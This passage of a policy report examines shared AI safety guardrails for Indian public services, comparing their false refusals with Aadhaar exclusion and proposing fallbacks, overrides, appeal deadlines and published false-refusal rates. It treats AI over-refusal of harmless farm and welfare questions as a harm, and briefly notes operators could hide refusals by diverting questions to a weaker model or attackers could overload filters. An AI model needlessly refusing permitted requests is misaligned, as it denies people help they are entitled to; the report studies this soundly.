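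Singh's revised proposal resembles the first row. Delhi's government chose something closer to the second in November. It made Aadhaar checks voluntary for its citizen data platform and allowed voter cards and driving licences, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026). As with a second guardrail, a fallback helps much less when the same people fail both checks.

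Citizens for Fraternity Forum, a civil society group, wrote to Singh asking that nobody lose welfare because of a missing voter card or a failed biometric check. It also called for other forms of identification and a working complaints system, according to The New Indian Express' *Civil society group urges Centre to delink welfare benefits from voter roll* (2026).

### Five suggestions from a decade of research

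Muralidharan and colleagues think Aadhaar is here to stay and make five suggestions for reducing the harm:

1. **Build in fallbacks.** Shops could check most customers offline and use the central system only once a year. Before deleting a card, officials should visit the household, and the record should show at least 12 months without use.
2. **Put the user's experience before savings.** Shared records could let people collect grain anywhere in India or choose cash instead.
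3. **Measure problems as they happen.** Call centres could make thousands of short calls a day to ask whether people got their benefits.
4. **Add questions about Aadhaar to national household surveys.** These would reach people who have dropped out of the programme's own records.
5. **Build trust between government and critics.** Officials should admit that some savings come from excluding people, and critics should accept that reducing corruption matters.

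The rule for deleting cards is much stricter than India's 2026 policy of disabling them after six months without use.

The third suggestion has the best evidence. In a randomised experiment in Telangana, the state told some officials that callers would ask farmers whether they had received a cash payment. The number of farmers who went unpaid fell by about 8 percent in those officials' areas, and the calls cost less than four cents for each extra dollar delivered. A guardrail operator that phoned people it had refused should ask what happened to them, not just whether they are satisfied. In the 2019 survey, 67 percent of people whom Aadhaar had excluded from a service still said they were satisfied with it.

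The suggestions do not remove the conflict of interest. Local officials in Andhra Pradesh who lost bribe income exaggerated the smartcards' faults, and the state nearly scrapped a system that worked. In Jharkhand, officials dismissed real cases of exclusion as exaggeration by activists. Calling people at random helps because neither a system's critics nor its defenders choose who answers.

### What UPI Lite can do in an outage

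UPI Lite is a local fallback for payments that lets a customer load a small balance onto her phone and spend it without a PIN. In December 2024 the Reserve Bank set the limits at 1,000 rupees per payment and 5,000 rupees for the balance. The payment skips her bank's main accounting system, so it can succeed when that system is overloaded.

Ordinary UPI Lite still needs a network connection on the shopkeeper's side, and NPCI still carries the message, so it would probably have helped little on 12 April 2025, when NPCI's own system was congested. A variant called UPI Lite X can move money between two nearby phones with no connection and settle later, but both phones need the right hardware. With either version, the customer must load the money before the outage, and the average UPI payment, 1,297 rupees, is above the 2024 limit.

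A backup filter for the farm line could follow the same design. It would run on the line's own server, using word lists and dose tables the operator sent in advance. As UPI Lite limits losses by capping the balance, the filter could limit harm by letting the line answer only low-risk questions, such as those about crop prices, and referring pesticide questions to an agronomist.

### Remedies for a shared guardrail

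Each remedy has a cost, and someone will try to abuse it:

| Remedy | On the farm line | Main cost | Likely misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human route | An agronomist takes refused calls | Staff, above all during an outage | Callers try to talk the agronomist into a dangerous answer |
| Local backup filter | Each line keeps a small filter of its own | Testing and updating every copy | Attackers overload the shared filter to reach the weaker one |
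| Override with a logged reason | The department releases a blocked answer or claim | Staff time and audits | Officials sell overrides or approve everything to clear the queue |
| Notice of refusal | The line tells the grower what happened and where to complain | Small | Attackers use the explanation to improve their requests |
| Deadline for appeal | A claim goes ahead if nobody decides in time | The department pays some false claims | Fraudsters flood the office so that it misses deadlines |
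| Staged updates | A few lines get each new version first | Urgent fixes reach the others later | The operator tests only where it expects success |
| Published false-refusal rates | The operator reports errors by language and group | Reviewers, and sensitive data about callers | The operator improves the rate by letting more harm through |

The human route and the override have the strongest support. Andhra Pradesh's generous exceptions did not stop its biometric programme from reducing theft. But village officials can vouch for neighbours they already know, while an official needs to understand pesticides to override a content filter on farming advice. The staffing needed for ordinary advice looks manageable. If MahaVISTAAR's guardrail wrongly refused 5 percent of 1.5 million questions, giving each caller five minutes with an agronomist would take 6,250 hours, or about four people's work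 for a year.

It also matters who holds the override. Kotwal and Ramaswami point out that Aadhaar left ration dealers in charge of a check meant to stop them from cheating. A dealer can tell a customer that the check failed and keep the grain. They prefer a scheme that Madhya Pradesh designed but abandoned just before launch, in which an independent agency would check people once a year and give them bar-coded coupons. By the same reasoning, someone outside the insurer would hold the override for crop insurance, because the insurer saves money on every refused claim.

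The evidence for notice comes mostly from the harm done without it, as when families in Jharkhand did not know that the state had cancelled their cards. Delhi's new rules require the responsible department to tell people about alternatives to Aadhaar. A guardrail should also show people their alternatives, and its notice could name the type of problem without revealing the score or word that triggered it.

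The evidence for deadlines is weaker, because India's 90-day limit on some small bank holds and Thailand's one-day pledge have no measured results yet. A deadline also has to pass before the harm happens. A family that waits thirty days misses a month's grain, and even one day may be too long for a grower with blight in the field, who needs the human route instead. For large claims, automatic payment after a missed deadline would be an obvious target for fraud, so the department might pay only part of the money.

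CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's failures make a strong case for staged updates, but a poor choice of test sites can make staging less useful. Kotwal and Ramaswami had expected India to try Aadhaar checks first in cities with good connections. Starting there would have limited the early damage, but success in Mumbai would have revealed little about whether the checks would work in a remote village. The first five services to use a guardrail should include at least one in a language with few speakers, with extra staff ready to take calls.

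### Publishing the refusal rate

In 2026 the columnist Pravin Kaushal proposed in The Wire that India's AI Safety Institute make the false-positive rates of safety classifiers public and auditable. Companies would have to disclose these rates to win government contracts. He was responding to Anthropic's classifiers, which send some requests about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. He argued that such filters hold back defenders while attackers face no filter.

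Kaushal gives no measured rates, and his argument is strongest as a case for finding out. Measuring them would be fairly cheap. Suppose a line receives 100,000 questions in Konkani and refuses 4,000. Reviewers check a random 400 of the refusals and judge 360 of them harmless. That implies about 3,600 wrong refusals. Nearly all the questions that got through were harmless too, so:

false-refusal rate ≈ 3,600 ÷ (96,000 + 3,600) = 3.6 percent

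Allowing for sampling error, the true rate would be between about 3.5 and 3.7 percent. Doing this for all 22 languages listed in India's constitution would take 8,800 reviews, or under 300 hours at two minutes each. The reviewers would need to know the languages, and they would sometimes disagree about what is harmless.

Kaushal does not ask for separate rates by language, but a single national rate could hide a serious problem. If a guardrail wrongly refused 2 percent of harmless questions from most callers and 25 percent from the one caller in 50 who spoke Konkani, the overall rate would be only about 2.5 percent. Rates by caste, disability or age would be harder to produce because a phone line doesn't normally collect this information and arguably shouldn't. A voluntary survey of a sample of callers would be safer than recording these details for everyone.

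The rules would also have to define a refusal. An operator that diverted difficult questions to a weaker model could report almost no refusals while giving many people poor answers. Publishing missed harms alongside false refusals would expose an operator that had reduced false refusals just by loosening the filter. A procurement condition binds only companies that sell to the government, so a ministry that built the national guardrail itself would have to impose the same duty on its own staff.

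### Who pays for a mistake

Aadhaar shows how a shared layer can make it unclear who is responsible. According to Kotwal and Ramaswami, the UIDAI has maintained that it only provides a platform and that ministries are responsible for how they use it. They reply that this would not excuse the UIDAI from investigating how many people its failures exclude. E.A.S. Sarma, a former finance ministry official, told Governance Now that the central government is responsible for badly issued Aadhaar cards because the UIDAI works under it.

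India does not appear to have a law that assigns liability when an AI guardrail wrongly refuses someone, but its rules for failed payments are a useful model. Under a 2019 Reserve Bank circular, if a UPI transfer leaves the payer's account but never reaches the payee's, the bank must return the money by the end of the next day. After that, the customer is owed 100 rupees a day without having to complain or work out which system failed.

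A fixed payment would suit refused benefit claims, because the department knows what it owed and when. The department could pay the farmer first, then recover the money from the operator or vendor if either caused the error. Refused advice is harder to compensate for, since a grower can rarely show that an answer would have saved the crop.

Liability would also influence where the operator sets its threshold. In the earlier example of ten calls, suppose the operator pays 1,000 rupees for each missed harm. The last column adds 700 rupees for each false refusal:

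| Block at or above | Cost if only missed harms count | Cost if both errors count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 rupees | 2,100 rupees |
| 0.50 | 1,000 rupees | 2,400 rupees |
| 0.75 | 2,000 rupees | 2,000 rupees |

An operator liable only for missed harms would choose a threshold of 0.30 and refuse three of the six harmless callers. If it were also penalized for false refusals, it would choose 0.75 and let two harmful calls through. Whoever sets the penalties therefore partly sets national content policy. Dangerous subjects such as poisons would need a much higher penalty for missed harms.

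Penalties may work poorly when the operator is a public body, because paying a ministry only moves money between government budgets. The operator's managers might respond more if the ministry could switch to another guardrail.
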